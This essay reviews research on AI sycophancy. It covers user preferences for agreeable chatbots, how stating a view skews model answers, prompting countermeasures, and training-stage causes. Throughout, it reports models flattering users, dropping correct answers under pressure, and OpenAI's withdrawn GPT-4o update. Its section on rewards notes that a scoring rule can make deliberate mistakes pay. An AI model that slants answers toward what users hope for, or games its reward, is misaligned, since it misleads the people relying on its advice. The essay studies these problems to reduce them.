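Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, labelled only A, B and C. When participants picked the one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Neither the topic nor the order of the chatbots clearly affected the choice.

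People who chose the sycophantic chatbot often said it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it had given the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity.

People don't necessarily go to chatbots looking for validation. In a separate survey, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people wanted emotional support and recognition much more from someone close to them than from a chatbot, but valued practical advice equally from both. When another group discussed a personal situation with a chatbot, the sycophantic version did better than the neutral one on emotional support and recognition, and about as well on practical advice. Someone could start using a chatbot for information and come to prefer a particular one because it is comforting.

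The preference lasted through the three-week experiment. Users of the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than users of the neutral or challenging one. Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from friends and family. They favoured friends and family, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. Feeling understood by the chatbot statistically accounted for much of this difference, but feeling more certain did not.

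The neutral chatbot was plainer than most commercial ones because the researchers had removed its validating phrases. These results therefore show that many people prefer a lot of agreement to almost none, but not that they want more agreement than a default chatbot already gives.

### More agreement than the default

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether people choose the advisor that agrees with them by asking participants, after each conversation, whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. The researchers carried out one such choice for 1% of participants, so each choice had a small chance of taking effect. Participants chose the same chatbot 65% of the time. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to do so after talking to the more sycophantic chatbot, a difference that could be due to chance. They also rated that chatbot 0.07 points less useful and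 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales.

These effects are tiny, but the estimate for demand is precise enough to show that making a chatbot this much more agreeable would not have meaningfully increased demand among these users. A better model made more difference, with people 5.6 points more likely to keep GPT-5.2 than the older GPT-4o.

The tasks probably contributed to this result. Someone working out a tax bill has little use for reassurance, and the extra sycophancy came with fewer facts. Someone whose marriage is failing might value reassurance highly. Participants who asked for a different chatbot also didn't know what they would get, so the 65% may partly reflect caution.

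In the first study in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was the default, one was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two were sycophantic to different degrees.

Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 with the accuracy-focused version and 4.41 with the default. The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the default on satisfaction, trust or respect. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest preference for extra agreement. But its results fit those of the other two studies: people like a default chatbot more than one that holds back agreement, and adding more agreement gains little. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already supply about as much validation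 as users want. The complaints that led OpenAI to withdraw an unusually flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025 also suggest a limit to how much users want.

Some of this preference may be for politeness. The accuracy-focused chatbot had instructions to stay respectful, but people rated it 0.78 points less respectful than the default, a bigger gap than for satisfaction or trust. Naveed and Fain did not vary tone separately from agreement, but Cheng and colleagues did in one of their experiments on imagined conflicts. A warm tone narrowed the gap between agreeing and disagreeing advisors in trust in their integrity, but not in perceived quality or willingness to return. Politeness therefore seems to make up for only part of what an advisor loses by disagreeing.

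### Whether users notice what agreement costs

The four versions in Naveed and Fain's study differed greatly in an automated test where a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. At the end, the accuracy-focused version still gave the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. On ordinary knowledge questions, with no user pushing for an answer, all four versions scored 53% or 54%.

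The participants couldn't see this, because a debate about banning single-use plastics has no correct answer to check against. In a second study, 198 people drafted two complaint emails, one of them about receiving the wrong headphones, and revised them with a chatbot's feedback. People who used the accuracy-focused version added the most words, but the final emails were about equally good with all four versions. Participants in both studies saw no harm from agreement, so we can't tell from the lower ratings whether people would knowingly give up accuracy for approval.

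Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had more reason to want accurate advice, because seven of their tasks had correct answers and paid a bonus for accuracy. But they rated each conversation right after deciding, probably before they knew whether they were right. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful, perhaps because it gave them less information rather than because they had noticed that its advice was misleading.

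Users can judge an advisor more easily if they later learn the outcome, as they do with a match or a share price. But hopeful users may still misjudge the advisor. The football fans remained just as biased even though they saw the results every week, and someone who explains away a defeat can also excuse the advisor for failing to predict it.

### Liking, intention and use

People don't always choose the advisor they rate more highly. Michael Inzlicht's *The AI Empathy Paradox* describes four studies by Joshua Wenger and colleagues in which people could receive an empathetic response from either a person or ChatGPT. They chose the person 57% to 62% of the time, although they rated the AI's responses as more empathetic and better at making them feel heard.

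| Study | What people said | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Wenger and colleagues | Rated AI responses above human ones | Mostly chose a human response |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful | Dropped out at similar rates whichever chatbot they had |
| Naveed and Fain, policy discussions | Were less satisfied with the accuracy-focused chatbot | Exchanged about as many messages with it |
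| Conlon and Schwardmann | Found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful | Were slightly less likely to keep it (may be chance) |

Ratings and behaviour clearly matched only in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. Their participants also preferred the newer model on every measure, and tended to ask for AI help with tasks where they later found it more useful and enjoyable.

Each kind of behaviour has a different weakness as a guide to everyday use. People may keep writing to a chatbot that disagrees with them to defend themselves, and may not return to it later. Participants in the three-week experiment earned a $10 bonus for finishing, so they had a reason to put up with a chatbot they disliked.

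A choice with consequences should predict use better than a rating does, because people have to use what they choose. But none of these studies followed people after the payments stopped, so they don't show which measure predicts use better. A company could find out by randomly giving some customers a less agreeable version and comparing how many customers still use each version months later.

### What companies supply

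If users rewarded ever more agreement, newer chatbots should be more agreeable than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann checked this by sending the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the leading consumer models of September 2026. They measured the share of reasons in each model's first reply that supported the user's leaning.

Every model gave more supporting reasons than opposing ones. About three quarters were less slanted than the experiment's default chatbot, and all were less slanted than its more sycophantic one. A few early models were somewhat less sycophantic, but otherwise there was no trend over time. Since 2024, the share of supporting reasons has changed by about −0.2 percentage points a year, which is indistinguishable from zero.

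Companies could make their models more sycophantic, since adding a single instruction did this in the experiment. The lack of a trend suggests that competition is not pushing them to. However, no model was neutral. Users may want a moderate slant that every company has learned to provide, or similar training methods may produce a similar slant whether or not users want it. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

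It may also miss some changes. About 27% of the replies gave no reasons for or against, and Conlon and Schwardmann scored these as perfectly balanced, which makes the models look more alike. The messages also concerned the same thirty decisions, few of them personal, so if a model became more sycophantic about marriage but not about tax, the change could go undetected.

First replies also can't show how a chatbot's answers change as it learns more about a user. Researchers at Penn State and MIT studied 38 people who used a chatbot in daily life for two weeks. They found that storing details about a user can make a chatbot more likely to agree with that user in long conversations. If so, one product could agree with a person more over time even if new models are no more slanted toward agreement than old ones.

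### Which questions people ask, and when they stop asking

People choose when to consult a chatbot as well as which one to use. If they mostly sought advice on questions where it corrects them least, amplification would be more common than the average experiment suggests. To test for this, Conlon and Schwardmann waited until participants had stated a leaning, then asked whether they would rather discuss the current task with a chatbot or save the conversation for a later task. They again carried out one of these choices for 1% of participants.

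Choices converged at least as much in the tasks people wanted to discuss as in other tasks, and perhaps more. People were keener to discuss complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less keen to discuss moral ones. They seem to have wanted help where they expected it to be useful.

This is good news about the thirty tasks, but the question measured only which of them people preferred to discuss, not how often they would consult a chatbot about a quarrel or a worrying symptom. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI, so people who are reluctant to discuss moral problems in an experiment may still discuss them in private.

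A user can also keep asking until she gets the answer she wants. Suppose a founder asks whether her firm will survive, and each chatbot independently has a 40% chance of saying yes. If she tries up to three chatbots and stops at the first yes, she has a 78% chance of hearing one (1 − 0.6³). The bias comes from her decision about when to stop, so it can occur even if none of the chatbots flatters her. Real chatbots often give similar answers to the same question, which would lower her chance of hearing a yes.

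None of these studies measured how often people do this. The closest is Ibrahim's experiment, in which people got responses to their situation from three unlabelled chatbots and most of them preferred the sycophantic one. But the researchers arranged all three conversations, so we don't know how many people would have looked for a second opinion if they hadn't liked the first.

People may not need to switch advisors to get agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an analysis of real conversations in which users pushed a chatbot toward validating them, and Naveed and Fain found, using a simulated user, that repeated pressure often works on a default model. Some users instead customise their chatbots to be more direct, according to TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic but it gives me dopamine hits*.

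People may also stop seeking advice sooner when an advisor agrees with them. In another of Ibrahim's experiments, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot, then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly, by 0.26 standard deviations, that they had already talked about it enough, and they expected to need slightly more effort to make the other person understand. In the three-week experiment, though, users of the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with other people as users of the neutral one. They may still have brought up fewer of the problems on which the chatbot had already sided with them, but the experiment did not record this.

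## How to ask for advice and how to present it

Users can change what they ask a chatbot, and the company running it can change the instructions the model receives and when its advice appears. Researchers have tested several of these changes, mostly by recording a model's answers or people's beliefs about subjects like caffeine. None of the tests measured a preference gap, so even a well-supported change may fail with people who badly want one answer.

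### Searches worded to fit a belief

People's beliefs affect the words they search for. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of this effect with 9,906 participants. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs about topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy, then wrote a search they would use to learn more. Depending on the topic, 9% to 34% of the searches were one-sided, such as "caffeine health risks".

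People's searches tended to lean toward what they already believed. The correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.24, but reached 0.34 when people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of that group said they had worded the search to confirm their belief.

Leung and Urminsky then randomly assigned people to search Google for phrases such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the groups' beliefs differed in the direction of their assigned phrases on all six topics. A check with caffeine searches found no difference in beliefs when people used different search terms but saw the same results, so the results changed people's minds, rather than the phrase alone. ChatGPT's answers to such phrases also moved beliefs, by about half a standard deviation on three of four topics, even though the answers acknowledged the other side.

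These studies measured beliefs, so they concern confirmation bias, but beliefs and hopes are hard to separate outside an experiment. In the weeks after the 2020 US election, people in more Republican states were more likely to search for "Trump won" than "Biden won", and many of them presumably both expected and wanted to read that.

Searching again didn't help. Among 130 people, those who searched twice ended up with beliefs at least as close to their original ones as those who searched once, though the sample was small. In a study of 431 people, thinking about the opposite search did help. The beliefs of people who searched for caffeine's benefits and those who searched for its risks differed by 1.67 points on a seven-point scale. The gap was about half as large, 0.87 points, when people first considered how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs.

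Leung and Urminsky also changed the answers instead of the searches. They had 793 people ask a chatbot how age affects mental ability. They instructed one version of the chatbot to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other to cover pros and cons and several perspectives. People who got the broader answer viewed ageing 0.58 points more positively afterwards, and found the answer just as useful and relevant.

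This is good evidence that a broader answer changes beliefs, but it doesn't show that the new beliefs were more accurate or that people with opposite views moved closer together. On the second point, a caffeine study found that people's earlier beliefs predicted their later ones less well when everyone had to search for "caffeine health benefits and risks" than when they wrote their own search. The reduction was modest, and Leung and Urminsky expect less benefit on subjects where people hold strong views and resist changing them.

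### Asking without stating a view

The equivalent advice for chatbots is to ask a neutral question. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They took 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta, and turned each into matching statements, some beginning with "I believe" or "I am convinced". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every version, and two models graded the answers for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15.

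Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while answers to statements scored higher by about 24% of the scale. The more certain the user sounded, the more sycophantic the answer was. Statements with "I believe" also got more sycophantic answers than statements with "the user believes".

Dubois and colleagues then tested three ways to reduce sycophancy in responses to statements. Telling the model to respond "without being sycophantic" lowered sycophancy by 0.62 on their statistical scale. Telling it to rewrite the statement as a question before answering lowered it by 0.97, and having one model do the rewriting and pass only the question to another lowered it by 1.68. The last method probably worked best because the answering model never saw the user's view, whereas in the other two the model had to disregard something it had already read.

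Part of the improvement may come from how the graders defined sycophancy. They scored answers for excessive agreement and for matching the user's preferences, but a neutral question contains no view to agree with. A model could recommend al dente pasta in both cases and get a lower sycophancy score when the user asked a neutral question. The pasta question also has no correct answer, so the scores can't show whether rewriting made the advice more accurate.

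In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 models, with and without a user's opinion. Every model was most accurate when the user suggested the right answer, less accurate when the user suggested nothing, and least accurate when the user suggested a wrong answer. Leaving out an opinion therefore makes the model more accurate if the user is wrong, but less accurate if the user is right. However, when a model gives the right answer only because the user suggested it, the user has not really gained a second opinion.

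The wording that misled the models most was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 57% to 28%. That result probably exaggerates the power of "we", since the question asks what "we" think and the user has just stated it. Saying "I am not very sure" had the least influence in either direction, so users who feel they must mention their guess should say they are unsure of it. All the models were open-weight and many were small. The larger ones resisted wrong opinions better.

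A question can also express a view, as "This is a good plan, right?" does. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) examines such tag questions across 106 models. A user can reveal a hope without stating a belief, as in a test prompt from *SyPS* (2026): "I really need you to tell me my view on this is reasonable." A neutral question has to leave out both the user's view and the answer they hope for.

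### When the advice appears

Writing down an estimate before asking for advice seems sensible because it lets people see how far the advice moved them and makes it harder to believe later that they had agreed with it all along. But someone who has committed to a number may feel obliged to defend it. In Ming's small forecasting pilot, the people who used a model to check an existing guess did worst, though nobody had assigned them to work that way.

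The experiments on AI advice can't show whether it helps to record an initial view before seeing the advice, because all the participants did so. Conlon and Schwardmann asked everyone for a leaning first, and the executives forecasting Nvidia's share price all began with a private forecast. Someone who does record an estimate should keep it out of the chat, because models respond strongly to a stated opinion.

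The evidence is better on what people lose once advice is available. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their chatbot nearly always got wrong.

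In the last two experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, with no penalty for declining. The table shows how often people declined.

| How the advice appeared | Money at stake | Declined, no AI available | Declined, AI available |
|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 32% | 2% |
| On request | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| Automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
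| Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% |

An earlier experiment in the series also measured confidence. When no money was at stake, people without AI gave correct answers 28% of the time and had an average confidence of 30 out of 100, while people with AI gave correct answers 10% of the time and had an average confidence of 76.

The finding matters for hopeful users because "I can't tell yet" is often the most accurate thing a founder can say about her firm, and a chatbot's fluent answer may lead her to abandon that judgment. The fall in accuracy doesn't show how accurate chatbots are in general, because Marcoccia and colleagues arranged for the advice to be wrong. Participants weren't necessarily foolish to answer, since someone who thinks a chatbot is usually right has a good reason to use its advice.

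Making people ask for advice did little to protect them, since they stopped answering "I don't know" about as readily when they had to request the advice as when it appeared automatically. Putting money at stake helped a little. People then requested advice less often and got more answers right when AI was available. A designer could instead ask users whether they know enough to answer before showing them any advice, but these experiments didn't test that.

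### Instructions to the model

Many users add instructions to their question, such as "be objective" or "give me a range of estimates". These instructions mostly target the model's own errors, which can mislead users even if the answer isn't tailored to please them.

Asking for several estimates has some support from research on people, who can be more accurate when they average several of their own guesses. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested whether this works for models. In one case, GPT-6.1 Sol read about a keen birdwatcher and estimated the chance that he both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. It answered 2% when asked for a single number. When asked for five estimates with weights, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%. Estimates from the same response aren't independent,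 so five of them are much less useful than five independent opinions.

Jhang ran 45 preregistered tests, covering biases such as anchoring (being pulled toward an irrelevant number). Only one showed an effect larger than the minimum he had set as mattering, and that effect was an increase in one model's errors. In a later experiment on probability problems, asking for weights as well as several estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Using those weights in the average, instead of counting each estimate equally, made almost no difference, so the error rose because the request made the estimates themselves worse.

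Telling a model to be rational does slightly better. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, tested 12 models on 16 questions that psychologists use to reveal human biases. In one, the model has been given $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In a matching scenario, it has been given $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are the same in both scenarios, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, so a consistent model should pick the same option both times.

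Instructing the model in a single sentence to think of itself as a rational investor raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3.3 points on questions about beliefs. The increase on belief questions was only marginally significant.

Longer instructions did no better on three of the questions about risk. A four-step procedure for choosing rationally brought no further improvement, and a summary of well-known human biases, with a warning to avoid them, lowered the rate of rational answers by about 29 points. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so newer ones may handle long instructions better. Still, users have little reason to expect that pasting a list of cognitive biases into a chat will make the answer more rational.

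Asking for base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened, looks more promising. Of Schoenegger's two assistants, the one that forecast better was told to start from base rates, but it was also told to follow other good habits, so its better forecasts can't be attributed to base rates alone. When a problem supplies the base rate, short step-by-step arithmetic also helps. In Jhang's experiment, it brought the models close to the lowest possible error. This arithmetic may have worked where Bini's four-step procedure failed because the steps in Jhang's problems led to a numerical answer, whereas Bini's problems were choices between gambles.

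Only indirect evidence supports asking a chatbot for the strongest case against a plan. In Powdthavee's fraud study, asking for a reason not to invest drew stronger warnings. But a chatbot can produce an objection to any plan, so getting one doesn't show whether the plan is good. The user has to judge how strong the objection is, and her hopes may affect that judgment.

Some evidence also supports plainly instructing the AI not to agree by default. This helped in Dubois's experiment, and Naveed and Fain's accuracy-focused chatbot resisted pressure better than the default one, though people liked it less.

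### One plan, described twice

To check whether a chatbot's answer is slanted in her favor, a user can present the same plan as someone else's. Suppose a founder describes her plan for a bicycle repair shop and asks a chatbot how likely the shop is to be open in three years. The chatbot's estimate is 60%. She then pastes the same description into a new chat but calls it a rival's plan, and the estimate is 35%.

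The plan is the same, so the two answers can't both be right. If the difference persists when she repeats each version several times, the chatbot's 60% depends partly on her being the one who hopes the plan will succeed.

She might average the two answers and settle on 47.5%. To see why this may not be accurate, let *m* be the chatbot's answer to someone with no stake in the shop. Suppose it adds *a* points to please the founder and subtracts *r* points when it thinks she would like the rival to fail:

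m + a = 60

m − r = 35

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *a* + *r* = 25. This is the total slant, but the two answers don't show how much of it is flattery of founders and how much is disparagement of rivals. If the chatbot only flatters founders, *a* is 25 and its neutral answer is 35%. If it only disparages rivals, *r* is 25 and its neutral answer is 60%. The average of the two answers equals the neutral answer only if *a* and *r* are equal.

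She could describe the plan as a stranger's to get closer to *m*, but *m* can be wrong too. If the chatbot is too optimistic about all small shops, or doesn't know that a large chain is about to open nearby, every version of the question will contain the same error. (Asking separately for the chance of failure may expose a further inconsistency.)

Base-rate evidence comes from outside the conversation. Suppose local records show that 50 of 200 similar repair shops (25%) were still open after three years, and the founder has a signed contract to service a delivery company's bicycles. If 40% of the shops that survived started with such a contract, compared with 20% of those that closed, the contract doubles her odds of surviving from 1:3 to 2:3, which is a 40% chance.

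The 40% may also be wrong, but she can check each part of it. Hope can still influence which shops she counts as similar. She might choose "shops run by someone as experienced as me", a group that may have a much better record but include only six cases. She should choose the comparison group before looking at how many shops survived, and ask the chatbot where its figures come from.

Real chatbots may show a much smaller gap than the one in this invented example. In Cho and Koshiyama's study, models gave nearly the same estimates for "you" as for "your friend", but they had no information about what the user hoped for. If the founder finds no gap, she can rule out this slant, but the estimate may still be far too high.

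### Measures the user has to choose

The table grades each measure by how directly researchers have tested it and what they found.

| Measure | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Broader answers from the chatbot | Changed people's beliefs in randomised experiments | Good, but accuracy untested |
| Considering the opposite search first | Halved the effect of wording in one experiment with people | Fair |
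| Asking a neutral question | Large effect on models' answers; not tested on users' beliefs | Fair |
| Telling the model not to be sycophantic | Smaller effect on models' answers | Fair |
| Asking for base rates | Helped models, usually alongside other instructions | Fair |
| Asking for the strongest contrary case | Indirect | Weak |
| Telling the model to be rational | Small improvement in older models | Weak |
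| Comparing "my plan" with "a rival's plan" | Can expose a slant by simple logic; no trial with users | Untested |
| Recording an estimate before seeing advice | No direct comparison | Untested |
| Asking for several weighted estimates | Little benefit, and sometimes larger errors | Poor |

Most of these measures work only if the user chooses to use them, and the people who most want a particular answer may be the least willing. A founder who has already told her parents about her shop has little desire to ask the chatbot to assess the plan as if it were a rival's. If she does ask and it estimates a 35% chance of success, she can decide that the chatbot misunderstood and ask again.

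Suppose that 50 mildly hopeful people overestimate their chances by 5 percentage points each, and 50 very hopeful people by 25. A measure completely removes the error for anyone who uses it. If 40 of the mildly hopeful people use it but only 10 of the very hopeful do, it reaches half the people but removes only 30% of the total error. A default setting that halved everyone's error would remove 50%.

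These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much less often very hopeful people take such steps. Leung and Urminsky give some reason for optimism about ordinary searches, where few people meant to confirm a belief. They asked 101 people about a "Search Broadly" button, and 84% were interested in using one. But it is easier to express interest in a survey than to press the button while waiting for a biopsy result.

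Companies can make some measures the default so that they don't depend on the user. People in Leung and Urminsky's chatbot study got broader answers without asking for them and found them no less useful. A company could also have its software turn statements into neutral questions before they reach the model. This rewriting could change what a user meant. People also sometimes reasonably want comfort, so Dubois and colleagues recommend exemptions for settings where users explicitly want reassurance. But if users can switch on an exemption themselves, the measure depends on them again, and a hopeful founder could choose reassurance when she needs a forecast.

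## Training advisors not to favour the wanted answer

Developers can also try to remove the model's tendency to agree with users, which would protect hopeful users even if they don't ask for it. To do that, developers have to know what causes the tendency, and recent work has cast doubt on the usual explanation.

### Learning from ratings

Developers train a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate examples of good answers. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones people preferred. Often a separate preference model learns to predict people's choices and then scores the chatbot's answers instead of them.

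Preference training is the usual explanation for why AI advisors favour the wanted answer. The best-known evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They analysed 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had used in training, using GPT-4 to label the answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether the answer matched the user's views, and then worked out which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

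Sharma and colleagues used Anthropic's preference model for Claude 2 to compare responses that corrected a user's misconception with responses that persuasively agreed with it. The model rated agreement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually rated a correction that explained the error above agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still rated agreement higher 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, even though the raters had not stated the misconceptions themselves.

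OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same problem in a product. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Its training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

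Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reaction. It began withdrawing the update three days after release. The episode shows that asking users whether they like a model is a poor way to detect flattery. It is unclear how much the ratings contributed to the problem, because the update made several changes at once.

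### Agreement before preference training

If preference training were the main cause, models should become much more sycophantic at that stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small open models whose developers had released a version from each training stage. The table shows the average results across the three models. The final versions of two models had also gone through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

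| Behaviour | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user argues | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validates the user or avoids challenging them | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

The biggest rise in sycophancy was in validating users, and it came during fine-tuning. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points.

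Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that the stage of training at which sycophancy appears depends on the behaviour. When a prompt included someone's claim about the answer, even models fresh from pretraining moved toward the claim, and they moved further if it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. When a user simply objected to an answer, those models mostly stuck to it, while every later version gave in more often. When the objection named another answer, most of the later versions abandoned firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones, which looks more like compliance than a weighing of evidence.

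The two studies seem to conflict, since Yang's models gave up correct answers most often straight after pretraining. But Yang's simulated users supported their objections with reasons and citations, while Yao's objection included neither. A model that has only been pretrained hasn't learned to hold a conversation, so its behaviour may depend heavily on how researchers set up the exchange.

The evidence about ratings has also become less clear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of human comparisons. On average, people preferred somewhat more validating answers, but ties were common, and the preference was often strongest where agreeing was appropriate.

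Ratings may still contribute to sycophancy. OpenAI writes that its fine-tuning examples come from "humans or existing models", and a model that learned flattery from ratings could pass it on in the examples it writes. The open models are also far smaller than the leading chatbots, whose developers may give ratings more weight. But a developer who corrects only the preference stage will probably leave much of the sycophancy in place.

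### Answers that users don't check

In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) argue that a company could gain from sycophancy even if nobody rewarded agreement. (Xiaoyu Cheng is an economist, not the Cheng who led the experiments on quarrels.) In their mathematical model, a company advertises how reliable its chatbot is, for example at graduate mathematics. A user asks about another subject, where the chatbot may be less reliable, and judges its reliability on that subject from its answer. The company wants the chatbot to look as good as advertised.

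Suppose a baker expects to sell 100 loaves a day at a new market, and the chatbot's evidence points to 60. A highly reliable chatbot might give that evidence 97% of the weight and answer 61. A less reliable one should give it only 30% and answer 88. But unreliable chatbots typically give cautious answers like 88, so the company that makes the chatbot does better if it sounds bolder. If the baker never checks the answers, the company's best policy is to multiply every departure from her expectation by 1.8. The less reliable chatbot then answers 78 instead of 88, exaggerating its disagreement with her, which is the opposite of sycophancy. If she checks a random quarter of the answers, the multiplier falls to about 1.2, but it stays slightly above 1 even if she checks them all.

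The result changes if the baker checks surprising answers more often than expected ones. The less reliable chatbot's answers tend to be further from the truth, so checks hurt it, and the company gains by giving answers that don't prompt a check. In Cheng and Reshidi's main example, the user rarely checks an answer close to what she expected and checks about a quarter of the very surprising ones. The best policy then moves about 85% of answers toward her expectation. For the baker, that would mean an answer between 88 and 100.

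Cheng and Reshidi prove that no pattern of checking makes complete honesty the company's best policy. Dropping rewards for agreement from training would not remove the company's incentive for sycophancy either. But sycophancy fades as the chatbot's real reliability approaches the advertised level.

No data support the theory yet, and it assumes that users know how the company turns evidence into answers, which few do. It is also about what the baker expects rather than what she wants. But if people examine unwelcome answers more closely than welcome ones, companies would have a similar reason to slant answers toward what people hope is true.

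### Scoring by outcomes and scoring by approval

A developer can score a model's forecasts against what happened rather than by whether people liked them. The Brier score is suitable because a model gets the best expected score by giving its actual probability estimate.

To see why, suppose the model believes an event has probability *p* and states *q*. If the event happens, the score is (1 − *q*)², and if it doesn't, the score is *q*². By the model's own belief, its expected score is:

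p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the model's answer. The first term is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the best answer is *p*. With a belief of 30%, the expected score is 0.21 for answering 30% and 0.57 for answering 90%.

Now suppose the developer also rewards the model for being close to what the user wants to hear. If *w* is the wanted answer and *a* is the weight on approval, the model does best by minimising:

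(q − p)² + a(q − w)²

Setting the derivative with respect to *q* to zero gives:

q = (p + a × w) ÷ (1 + a)

Suppose a founder asks a model about her firm's chances of success. She hopes to hear 90%, but the model's estimate is 30%. If approval has a weight of 0.5 and accuracy a weight of 1, the highest-scoring answer is (0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) ÷ 1.5, or 50%. If a rival who hopes to hear 0% asks the same question, the highest-scoring answer is 20%.

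| Weight on approval | Answer to the founder | Answer to the rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| 0.1 | 35% | 27% | 8 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| 1 | 60% | 15% | 45 points |

Even a small weight on the user's wishes changes the answer, because a slight shift away from the honest answer barely reduces accuracy but immediately brings the answer closer to what the user wants. Better knowledge doesn't prevent this. A model that correctly estimates the chance at exactly 30% will still give the founder a figure of 50%.

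Real ratings are messier than this, since people also reward accuracy and clear writing. But the formula fits OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update.

### Training on the outcomes of forecasts

Several groups now train models on outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system in which a model searches for information, forecasts real events and learns from the results day by day. The reward is the negative Brier score, which ranges from −1 (worst) to 0 (best), and a model that fails to give a valid probability gets −1.

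Xu et al. (2026) report in their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that one fairly small model trained with such scores matched the accuracy of larger leading models and was better calibrated. Another group trained a model on tens of thousands of questions written from news stories, but has not tested it in expert tournaments or with real money.

Developers can use a similar reward for ordinary questions. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model gives an answer and its confidence in that answer. It earns a point for being right, minus the Brier score of its confidence. The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *p* as its confidence, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which increases with *p*. A model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer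 it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence, but it would earn 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.25 on average.

A logarithmic score also rewards honest probabilities, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that it would make it worthwhile to cheat by making a deliberate mistake. With natural logarithms, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberate mistake would score 0.

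These rewards don't depend on what the user wants, but the model may still be influenced by it. One of Yang's open models, OLMo 3, went through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers after its preference training. It agreed with users' opinions 82% of the time before this stage and 94% after it. The comparison doesn't show why, but rewarding correct answers on some questions did not stop the model from agreeing with people on others.

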